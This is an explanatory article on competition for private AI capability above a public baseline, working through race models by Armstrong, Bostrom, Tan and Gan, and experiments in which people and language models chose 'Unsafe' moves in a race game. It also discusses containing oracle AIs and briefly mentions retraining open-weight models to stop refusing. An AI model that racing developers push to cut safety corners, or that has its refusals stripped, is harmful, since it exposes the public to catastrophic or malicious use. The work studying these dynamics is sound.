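# Competition for private AI capability above a publicly available baseline

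## What are the public baseline and the private margin?

Competition for private AI capability above a public baseline would occur if companies or states tried to own a better AI system than the very capable one everybody could use. Writers on AI disagree about whether they would do this. The disagreement goes back to a worry about a kind of machine called an Oracle AI.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that only answers questions and does not act in the world itself. They examined this design as one way around a more general problem, that an AI far above human level would have great power to direct the future and might have flawed goals. An Oracle AI seems easier to contain than a system that can operate machinery or move money, but they found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

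### The power of whoever asks the questions

Containing an AI system does not constrain what its owner does with it. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that an oracle that worked exactly as intended would still be a source of immense power, and could give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Grace (2014) summarizes the point in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, saying that an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended.

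Bostrom compares the oracle, an AI that answers questions, with a "genie", an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. An oracle's owner can ask for the easiest way to get something done and follow the instructions step by step, or ask for the source code of a genie and run it. So, as Grace notes, the two types hardly differ in what they ultimately make possible, and they differ mainly in how one might keep them under control. Building an oracle that accepts questions only from a designated authority would not be enough to control it, since someone might corrupt or blackmail that authority.

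Brenner (2026), writing about intelligence agencies in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that even the most capable AI will be limited in its ability to make predictions and to stand in for strategic decision-making. If he is right, sole control of an oracle is worth less than Bostrom supposes. But a reader could accept both claims, because Brenner has in mind the technology that national security agencies are now adopting, while Bostrom stipulates a system that is superhuman in every domain.

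### Letting everyone ask

If the danger is that only one party can consult an AI system, an obvious remedy is a public advisor, meaning an AI system, possibly superhuman, that anyone may consult on equal terms.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk proposed something close to this when they founded OpenAI in December 2015. They explained the plan in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander excerpted and criticised in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman expected the group's work to surpass human intelligence, and said that everyone would be able to use it instead of, say, just Google. Levy asked whether this would also empower a villain. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs in many hands would probably stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a villain who held the one AI vastly stronger than all others.

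Others have since proposed different owners. *AI to Aid Democracy*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, argues for a "public option" that a government would develop and offer to all its citizens. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, imagines a worldwide federation of AIs that no single body owns, that any AI may join, and that people pay for locally as they pay for internet access. These schemes also differ in what they give away, which matters more for the question of racing. OpenAI's founders meant to give away the technology itself so that anyone could build on it, whereas a government service could provide only the answers.

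Alexander's main objection is to giving away the technology. Suppose a careful team discovers the principles of superhuman AI and holds off building it until testing is complete, but publishes what it has found. A careless team can then download the plans and build the thing at once, so that the least careful person in the world sets the pace. A public advisor that gives only answers escapes this objection in part. It does not escape altogether, because on Bostrom's argument the plans for a more dangerous system could be among the answers, and somebody would have to decide which questions the advisor must refuse. (Bostrom's own view of openness, as Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reports it, is that sharing technical work does good in the short term but can worsen the race in the long term.)

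Alexander has a second objection, which applies to any public advisor. If AI went from roughly animal level to vastly superhuman within weeks, hardly any time would pass between the first useful system and the point at which nobody controls the systems. Equal access would then come too late to help, so the remedy assumes fairly gradual progress and AI that does what its users ask.

### Two predictions

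Would a public advisor stop rivals from racing? To race, here, is to develop AI faster, or with less safety work, than one would if every rival had to do the same. Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 28*, summarises Bostrom's account of how this comes about: several projects are close to success, the first to finish will reap substantial benefits, and so all sides may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. On the first prediction, a public advisor takes away the thing they are racing for. The argument is short enough to set out in full:

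1. Rivals race because the first to own a superhuman advisor gains something that the others lack.
2. If everyone may consult the same advisor, nobody gains that.
3. So, rivals no longer have a reason to race.

The argument applies to fear as well as ambition. A government that would prefer to move slowly may still hurry because it fears a rival's monopoly, but it has no reason for that fear if no monopoly is possible.

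Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives a result of this kind from a formal model. Every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from one shared frontier (the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, released or not). No laboratory can then get ahead, which removes the contest. Publication also has an effect that the three-step argument leaves out. Because each laboratory's research now moves everybody's frontier, each bears all the added risk of catastrophe that its research causes, rather than only a share. In the model, the laboratories slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

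The second prediction is that the race continues, but for a different prize. Its supporters can point out that step 2 assumes, without saying so, that nobody can consult anything better than the public advisor. If that assumption is false, rivals who can afford to will compete for the capability by which a private model exceeds the public one. The founders' 2015 plan left room for this. Altman promised that OpenAI's work would be available to everyone, and added, "If you take it and repurpose it you don't have to share that."

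Gan says that real releases fall short of his ideal because they come with a lag, laboratories keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. His result also concerns shared findings, and a public advisor need not share any. The advisor's owner could let anyone question the current model while keeping the research for the next one secret, and Gan's proof does not show that the contest would stop in that case. His model therefore supports the first prediction only for much more thorough sharing than a public advisor requires.

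The value of a small private lead over the public advisor depends on the use. A correct diagnosis is worth about the same to a patient whatever advisor others have, so the patient loses little if a richer patient's advisor is slightly better. In contests, such as trading against another firm or planning a campaign against another army, a slight edge might decide the whole outcome. If most of the value of a private lead comes from uses like diagnosis, a good public advisor nearly eliminates it, but if most comes from contests, the public advisor helps everyone and leaves the contest much as it was.

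Alexander considered the possibility that rich people would buy premium AIs and thought it trivial, since "rich people get premium versions of things" is a far smaller harm than the destruction of the human race. That ranking is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether people would compete for the premium versions and how carelessly they would do it. Careless competition could itself lead to the destruction of the human race.

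The first step of the argument is also open to question. Miles Brundage, in comments that Grace published with her summary of the collaboration chapter, observed that arms races can come from ordinary market competition between firms as well as from state programmes. A company may hurry to win next year's customers without seeking a monopoly on superhuman advice, and a public advisor would change its incentives only to the extent that customers were satisfied with the public advisor.

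### The terms, with numbers

The public baseline is the level of AI capability that everyone can use, through a free service or a model that anyone may download. The private margin is how far the best privately held model exceeds that baseline. The lag is the time the baseline takes to match the current capability of the best privately held model.

Suppose that one could score capability on a single scale. The baseline stands at 80 and the best private model at 100, so the margin is 20. If the baseline reaches 100 in four months, the lag is four months, and the baseline has been gaining five points a month. These numbers are invented and the scale has no natural unit, but they are enough to show that margin and lag can move separately. What happens to the margin depends on what the private developer does in the meantime:

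| | Best private model | Public baseline | Private margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| In four months, if private progress stops | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| In four months, if the private model gains 5 points a month | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| In four months, if the private model gains 10 points a month | 140 | 100 | 40 |

The baseline reached 100 on the same day in all three futures, so the lag measured at the start was the same. But the private owner has lost its whole advantage in one future and doubled it in another.

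Gan's scenario is less artificial. His capability index runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, the index takes 18 months to reach 1, but it reaches 0.5 only after about 15 because better models speed up research. By his equations, a baseline that always trailed by four months would be about 0.06 behind at the end of the fourth month and about 0.59 behind at the end of the eighteenth. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, and his model doesn't include such a baseline. But on any accelerating path, a constant time lag produces a growing capability margin.

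The margin differs from the lead over a particular rival. Say the first company's private model is at 100, the public model is at 80, and a second company has a private model at 95. The first company's margin is 20, because it is measured from the baseline, but its lead over the second company is only 5. A third party whose own best model is at 30 would trail by 70 without a baseline, but it can use the public model and trail by 20. The margin is therefore the largest lead the best model can have over anyone, provided that everyone can actually use the baseline.

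Dominance requires a sufficient lead over all rivals at once, not just a margin over the public baseline. The scale does not measure the practical value of a margin, so a margin of 20 could give its holder a slightly better product or decide a war.

### What serves as a baseline today

Free chatbots now serve as the baseline, as do open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Neither is fully a public advisor, because neither is available to everyone on equal terms.

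Companies that run free chatbots limit how much a person can ask without paying, and commonly keep longer answers and stronger models for subscribers. Open-weight models have no such limits, but the larger ones need hardware that few households own. The figure of 80 is therefore an idealisation, since a student with a phone and a firm with a data centre have different baselines even if both can reach the same websites.

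The baseline also depends on what chatbots refuse to do. Developers train them to decline some requests, especially for help with weapons or computer intrusion, so the baseline might be 80 for a question about tax law and close to zero for one about breaking into a network. Anyone with a version that doesn't refuse has a far wider margin in computer intrusion than a general score would show, and rivals have an obvious use for a margin there. Users can often retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, which narrows this gap but also gives careless and malicious people the help that the refusals withheld.

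*AI to Aid Democracy* objects that a few large companies decide how people engage with their AIs and what access people get. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) warns that the frontier could become accessible only inside a handful of private companies, and proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing power instead. Private ownership affects both predictions because a company that offers a free chatbot can also hold a stronger model that it sells or keeps to itself, and so influences both the baseline and the margin. It can raise the 80 by releasing more, or protect the 20 by releasing later. An open-weight developer has less control, since it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it still chooses whether to publish the next one.

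## Why do AI developers race, and how do models describe it?

The argument that a public advisor would end the race depends on the claim that developers hurry because the first to finish gains something the others lack. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this motive, and later work on AI races usually refers back to it.

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A larger μ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. If μ is 10, abandoning all precautions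 rarely changes who wins, but if μ is 0.1, it matters more than capability does.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### Deriving the level of safety

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was roughly true of AI research, because people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then face the same choice, and the equilibrium is a safety level s that no team wants to change once all have adopted it.

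1. If all teams choose s, each wins with probability 1/n.
2. Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. It now also wins when its capability falls short of its best rival's by less than ε, which adds ε/μ to its chance of winning.
3. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the cut gains the team ε × se/μ.
4. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous by ε. This matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n.
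5. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least ne. This agrees with the paper's formula for the chance of disaster below that point, 1 − μ/(ne).

With three teams, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, safety is 1.5/3 = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Because e = 1, a team's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its safety level, or 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167. A team that cuts its safety to 0.4 wins 40% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.160. A team that raises it to 0.6 wins 27% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.163, so neither change leaves the team better off.

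All three teams would do better with full precautions, since each would then expect a payoff of 0.333, twice as much. But a team that then cut its safety to 0.9 would win 40% of the time and expect 0.36, so the arrangement would not last without enforcement.

### Rivals, enmity and information

More teams make the race more dangerous. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of disaster is 25% for two teams, 50% for three and 75% for six. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which seldom happens in a crowded race.

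More enmity makes losing worse for a team. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the three-team example, ne equals μ and the teams take full precautions, so the risk falls from 50% to zero. Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a team scores its own success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −1. If we rescale these scores so that a disaster is 0 and the team's own success is 1, a rival's success is worth 0.5, so e = 0.5. A worse disaster would lower e further and make the teams more careful.

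In the example, if each team knows its own capability but not the others', it sets its safety at a third of its capability. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, sets its safety at only 0.5, and weaker teams set theirs lower. The chance of disaster rises to 62.5%.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to set its own safety below s minus the gap. It prefers to let the leader win if overtaking would leave it with an expected payoff below s(1 − e). The leader can therefore set its safety as high as the gap divided by e without being overtaken. When e is 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster, and one who is ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions. Averaged over all the gaps that might occur, the risk is 63.0%.

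These results have exceptions. Ignorance is always safest, but when enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

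### Patent races

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a more recent model of AI competition, points out that the race in Armstrong's model is static, meaning each team chooses once and cannot respond to its rivals. Economists had worked for decades on how to model rivals who respond to each other in patent races.

In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, a firm's past research does not affect its present chance of discovery. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), observe that such a contest is hardly a race, because no firm can pull ahead. Firms compete hard until one makes the discovery.

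They then add experience to the model. Two firms spend money at a fixed rate, and each firm's chance of discovery grows with the time it has spent. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone, but both would lose money if neither ever gave up. A firm that starts even a day earlier then ends up with no rival. If both stayed in, the early firm would be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and the late firm would then have to quit. The late firm can foresee this, so it drops out at the start, which economists call pre-emption.

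Pre-emption weakens if the laggard can leapfrog the leader. For example, if research has two stages, a firm that is behind in the first may still finish it first by luck. Pre-emption also weakens when news of progress travels slowly, because a laggard can catch up before the leader notices. In either case, a laggard may stay in the race if it is not too far behind, but gives up if it is far behind.

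In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers describe a race in which firms can vary their effort as it unfolds. They called their model a tug-of-war, according to *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), a mathematical study of related games. In the model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows.

So competition in these models is fiercest when the race is close, as it is in Armstrong's model when capabilities are public. The models differ on what happens when rivals can see each other's positions clearly. In the patent race, a laggard that sees it is behind quits, which ends the contest. In Armstrong's model nobody quits, because staying in is free and a team that left would still suffer the disaster. AI development is expensive, so laggards may well quit, but they would still face the shared danger.

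The evidence for the patent models is mixed. Doraszelski (2003) describes a race that existing models could not explain. Celera Genomics, a private company, challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, and the Project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera was the underdog, but it finished a draft first, in 2000. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model in the laboratory and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. But in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players who were level made the most effort.

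### Disaster as a shared cost

A patent race has no catastrophe in it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, adds one to a pre-emption game between two states. The first to deploy a very capable AI pays a cost I. With probability π the AI works and is worth V, and otherwise a disaster costs each state D. The follower receives a share S of the value. The two payoffs are:

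- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is.

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 10. Leading is better than following when V exceeds 2, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". At V = 6, the leader's expected payoff is −3 and the follower's is −5, so each state would rather be the one to deploy. If D rises to 100, the lower threshold stays at 2 and the upper one rises to 102.

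The conclusion assumes that the rival will deploy if one waits. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than −3. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful result, in which mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way. That distinction is fair, but it means his model assumes that the rival will deploy without explaining why.

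Armstrong's model also differs from Tan's on deterrence, since the prospect of a worse disaster makes Armstrong's teams more careful. This is because each team decides how safe its own AI will be, whereas a state in Tan's model decides only whether to go first, and the odds of disaster are the same whichever state does.

Tan also considers a state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If the state in the example above puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40%, the threshold for deployment falls from 2 to zero. The state would then deploy even an AI with no economic value to keep its rival from going first. Tan finds this reasoning among AI developers such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who by his account argued for being at the frontier to gain influence over the industry's safety standards.

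### People and language models in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and always paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an expected length of nine. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100. The winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe rounds, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

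The payoffs make it hard for players to stay safe. If both choose Safe for nine rounds, they split the prize and each ends with 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe takes the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, this carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99.

The researchers had predicted in advance that players would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The test statistics imply more Unsafe play in that group, although one figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

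The findings about rivalry come from unplanned analyses. In a regression without interactions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the regression included the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed. Everyone had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a race. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike the disasters in Armstrong's and Tan's models.

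Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, with 60 runs each. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Telling a model that the company's executive was more or less willing to take risks could change its rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

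They also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16%, then 27%, then 22%, and GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%, so neither rose steadily with the number of rivals as Armstrong's model might suggest. But this is a poor test of that prediction because the payoffs also changed with the number of players. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, because the researchers checked comprehension only in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

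### One winner and nothing for the rest

Each of these races has a single prize, and second place is worth little or nothing. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes the patent models of Loury and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz, in which the first firm gets a patent of value v and the others get zero.

| | Winner receives | Others receive |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1, if the AI is safe | 1 − e, if the AI is safe; nothing at e = 1 |
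| Loury; Dasgupta and Stiglitz | v | 0 |
| Tan | (1 − S)V, if the AI is safe | SV, if the AI is safe; Tan expects S to be near 0 |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | 100 plus round payoffs, barring a setback | Round payoffs of 0.6 to 2.4 |

In ordinary markets, a firm that finishes second can still earn profits. Some recent models therefore replace the winner's prize with a stream of profits that rises with a firm's own technology and falls with its rivals', as in *Racing to Ruin* and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Gan keeps a commercial prize, but a laboratory that arrives later still has some chance of winning it.

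In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives a large enough share of the value. With the numbers used above, that share is about 45%, at which point both thresholds equal 22. Tan sets the share near zero because he expects the first state with such an AI to dominate the other in every domain. The model takes this judgment about how much power a lead confers as given.

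## What happens in these models when everyone shares a baseline?

A public baseline could change what the losers of a race keep and how far apart the competitors start. Armstrong and colleagues' model had no baseline, so the calculations that follow extend their formula and are not their results.

That formula sets each team's safety at μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, μ the range of their capabilities and e their enmity. In the earlier example, with n = 3, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, safety was 0.5.

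### Adding a baseline to the safety formula

If a public model adds 1 to every team's capability, capabilities run from 1 to 2.5 instead of from 0 to 1.5. The same team wins as before, and a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of overtaking a rival by as much as before. The range is still 1.5 wide, so safety stays at 0.5.

A public model would more plausibly help weak teams most, because strong teams may already have something better. Suppose it closes half of each team's distance from the top of the range. A team at 0 rises to 0.75, a team at 1 rises to 1.25, and a team at 1.5 gains nothing. The range is now 0.75 wide. Because the teams are closer together, a team that cuts safety by a given amount overtakes more rivals, so safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

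A baseline could also make defeat less bad. If the losers keep a public advisor that makes defeat half as good as victory, e falls to 0.5 and safety rises to 1.

To halve e, the baseline must be worth as much to a team as everything that victory adds. Suppose that everyone keeps the baseline, worth b, whoever wins, that victory adds 1, and that a disaster destroys everything. The winner then has 1 + b and a loser has b, so e equals 1/(1 + b), which is one half when b is 1. A baseline worth a quarter of what victory adds lowers e only to 0.8 and raises safety only to 0.625.

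| Effect of the baseline, with three teams | μ | e | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lifts every team equally | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Halves the range of capabilities | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Halves enmity | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Halves both | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

So a baseline makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it narrows the range of capabilities. The same holds if teams can see each other's capabilities, since the leader's safety is then its lead divided by enmity. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, halving the lead lowers safety from 0.2 to 0.1, while halving enmity raises it to 0.4.

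These calculations are approximate because they assume that capabilities remain evenly spread, which a strict minimum would prevent. If the public model lifted every team below 0.75 to exactly 0.75, all three teams would tie one time in eight, and a team could win those ties with a tiny cut in safety. That would raise its chance of winning from 33% to 42%, so at e = 1 no common level of safety would last.

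The most important assumption is that the losers keep the baseline. A winner with enough power could switch off the public advisor, or take away whatever people had gained from it. In that case b is worth nothing to a loser, e returns to 1, and the only remaining effect is the narrower range.

### Openness, pausing and monopoly

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives reasons to expect both changes. By openness he means releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Developers who share algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so he expects more of them to be near the state of the art when the first superintelligent AI arrives. This corresponds to a smaller μ and possibly a larger n in the formula.

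His main worry about a close race is that no developer can pause without risking its lead. If the final safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do it and still finish first. One whose rivals are a month behind would probably lose its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept the slower speed. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

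However, Bostrom thinks a close race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Developers who expect to share fully in those benefits even if they lose also have less reason to put speed before safety, which corresponds to a lower e.

Bostrom adds an exception to the point about monopoly. Suppose that building the AI takes several key ideas, say three, and that plenty of computing power already exists. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in the time available, ten researchers working together have a 65% chance. (The percentages are invented, but the formula is Bostrom's, and he calls it too simple to be realistic.) When all development is secret, the group has a 28% chance of finding all three ideas and the individual has a 0.1% chance, so the group is about 276 times as likely to succeed. If openness makes two of the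 ideas public, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one. A very small team could then find it and capture everything, so openness would make that kind of monopoly more likely.

Bostrom tentatively judges that a closer race is, on the whole, bad for humanity's long-term survival. But he favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

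His argument against full openness, like Alexander's, applies less strongly to a public advisor that gives only answers. In the formula, e falls, and μ may change little unless rivals can use the answers to build comparable systems.

### Gan's contest over arrival dates

Armstrong's formula has no dates in it, so it cannot show how much a baseline would slow anyone down, but Gan's model can. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A larger share brings forward the date T at which the takeoff period ends and the laboratory's AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. But it also leaves less time for the safety research that, in the model, makes every later stage less dangerous.

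The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize. The chance that laboratory i wins it is

exp(−κTᵢ) ÷ [exp(−κT₁) + exp(−κT₂) + … + exp(−κT_N)]

where N is the number of laboratories and κ determines how much an early arrival counts. Only differences between arrival dates affect the result. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning.

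If a public advisor brought every laboratory's arrival forward by six months, each laboratory's chance of winning would stay the same. Raising every team's capability equally also changes nothing in Armstrong's model. Here, however, the earlier arrival would do harm, because every laboratory would have six months less to learn about safety.

Suppose the laboratories are level and one considers arriving a month later. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). He defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which a month's delay reduces H.

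1. Each laboratory accounts for 1/N of the danger, so if only one delays, H falls by V/N.
2. The delay costs that laboratory r, the monthly rate at which it discounts later profits.
3. It also costs the laboratory some of its chance at the prize. This loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is now the prize's share of the industry's total value.
4. The laboratory therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which means that V must be at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

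Gan calls this last quantity the racing hurdle. With three laboratories, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, it is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all the laboratories to the same pace, the hurdle would be 0.25%. A shared delay does not lower any laboratory's chance at the prize, and it reduces H by the whole of V.

| Three laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
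|---|---|---|---|
| Head start counts twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Racing, Gan's main case | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Head start counts half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Head start counts for nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures all depend on assumptions about a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability.

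The common pace is also extremely slow. The laboratories in the model discount the future at only 3% a year, and the model leaves out what they earn from customers along the way, so they lose little by waiting. If the common rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best it can achieve is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### Publishing every finding at once

Gan's proof that immediate publication would slow laboratories to the common pace uses the same comparison between the value of a month and the loss from delay. Because the laboratories share one frontier, they all arrive on the same date. That date and the total danger depend on z, the average share of computing power they devote to capability.

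1. Since the laboratories always arrive together, each has a 1/N chance of the prize whatever it does.
2. Each laboratory's payoff is exp(−H(z)) × exp(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/N), where Π is the prize and B is the rest of a laboratory's value. The last factor is constant, so a laboratory can affect its payoff only through the danger and the arrival date.
3. If one laboratory does slightly more research, z rises by 1/N of that amount. This brings the shared arrival date forward, which is worth r per month, and adds danger, which costs V per month.
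4. The factor 1/N applies to both the gain and the cost, so it cancels. Each laboratory stops where V = r, which is also where a common rule would stop.

The proof establishes how much research the laboratories do in total, but not how they divide it. It also assumes that no laboratory does capability research outside the shared frontier.

### Delayed and partial sharing

The three ways real releases fall short of this ideal affect the result differently. A delayed release gives the laboratory a head start for the length of the delay, so part of the contest returns. Private research gives each laboratory its own reason to speed up again. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, so domestic laboratories could slow down together and still face a contest with laboratories abroad that read everything they publish. Restricting publication to domestic laboratories would help only if foreign ones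 could not get access.

The effect of a lag is easy to overestimate. Suppose that each finding becomes public four months after a laboratory makes it, so that nobody can stay more than four months ahead. By Gan's formula, a laboratory with the full four-month lead over two level rivals has a 40% chance of the prize, compared with 55% for a year's lead. The lag therefore limits the reward for a large lead. But if the laboratories start level, what matters to each is the reward for a small one. The first month of lead still multiplies a laboratory's odds by 1.08, even though its rivals could catch up later, so the hurdle remains 8.3%. (Gan does not work through this case. The conclusion assumes that level rivals have already found for themselves whatever the others publish four months late.)

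A lead of a few months may also be profitable in itself. Bostrom observes that someone who learns before others that an important technology has become feasible can make money by trading on that knowledge.

A public baseline would slow a close race if it made a head start less decisive, for example by letting customers wait for the public model instead of committing to the first private one. Gan's closest result comes from a test of his assumptions in which a head start counts half as much. The test wasn't meant to represent a baseline, but it gives some idea of the scale. The hurdle falls from 8.3% to 4.5%, the takeoff lasts 29.4 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. That 26-percentage-point reduction is large, but a common pace would reduce the risk by 69 points.

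A baseline that reduced the size of the prize would have the same effect, because the hurdle depends only on κ multiplied by π. If the prize falls from three times the rest of a laboratory's value to one times that value, π halves to 0.25 and the chance of catastrophe is again about 49%.

Weakening the contest helps less if AI is less dangerous than Gan's main case assumes. When full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common pace, compared with 91% in the main case. Most of the remaining gap exists because each laboratory still ignores the danger its research creates for the others, and a baseline that left their research separate would not change that.

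### New contenders

So far the number of laboratories has stayed the same. A strong baseline might also bring in new ones, by giving outsiders a better place to start from. In Gan's model this raises the hurdle for everyone:

| Laboratories | Racing hurdle per month | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
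| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

This happens for two reasons. With more laboratories, each causes a smaller share of the total danger, so it takes less of that danger into account. Each also has more rivals it could take the prize from by arriving early. With four laboratories, each spends the maximum the model allows, which is all its computing power except the 5% reserved for safety.

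New contenders can therefore cancel a baseline's other benefits. Suppose a baseline halves κ but also allows two new laboratories to join two existing ones. By Gan's formula, the hurdle rises from 5.0% to 5.8%, so the race is slightly faster. Similarly, in Armstrong's formula, a baseline that halves e and doubles n leaves safety unchanged.

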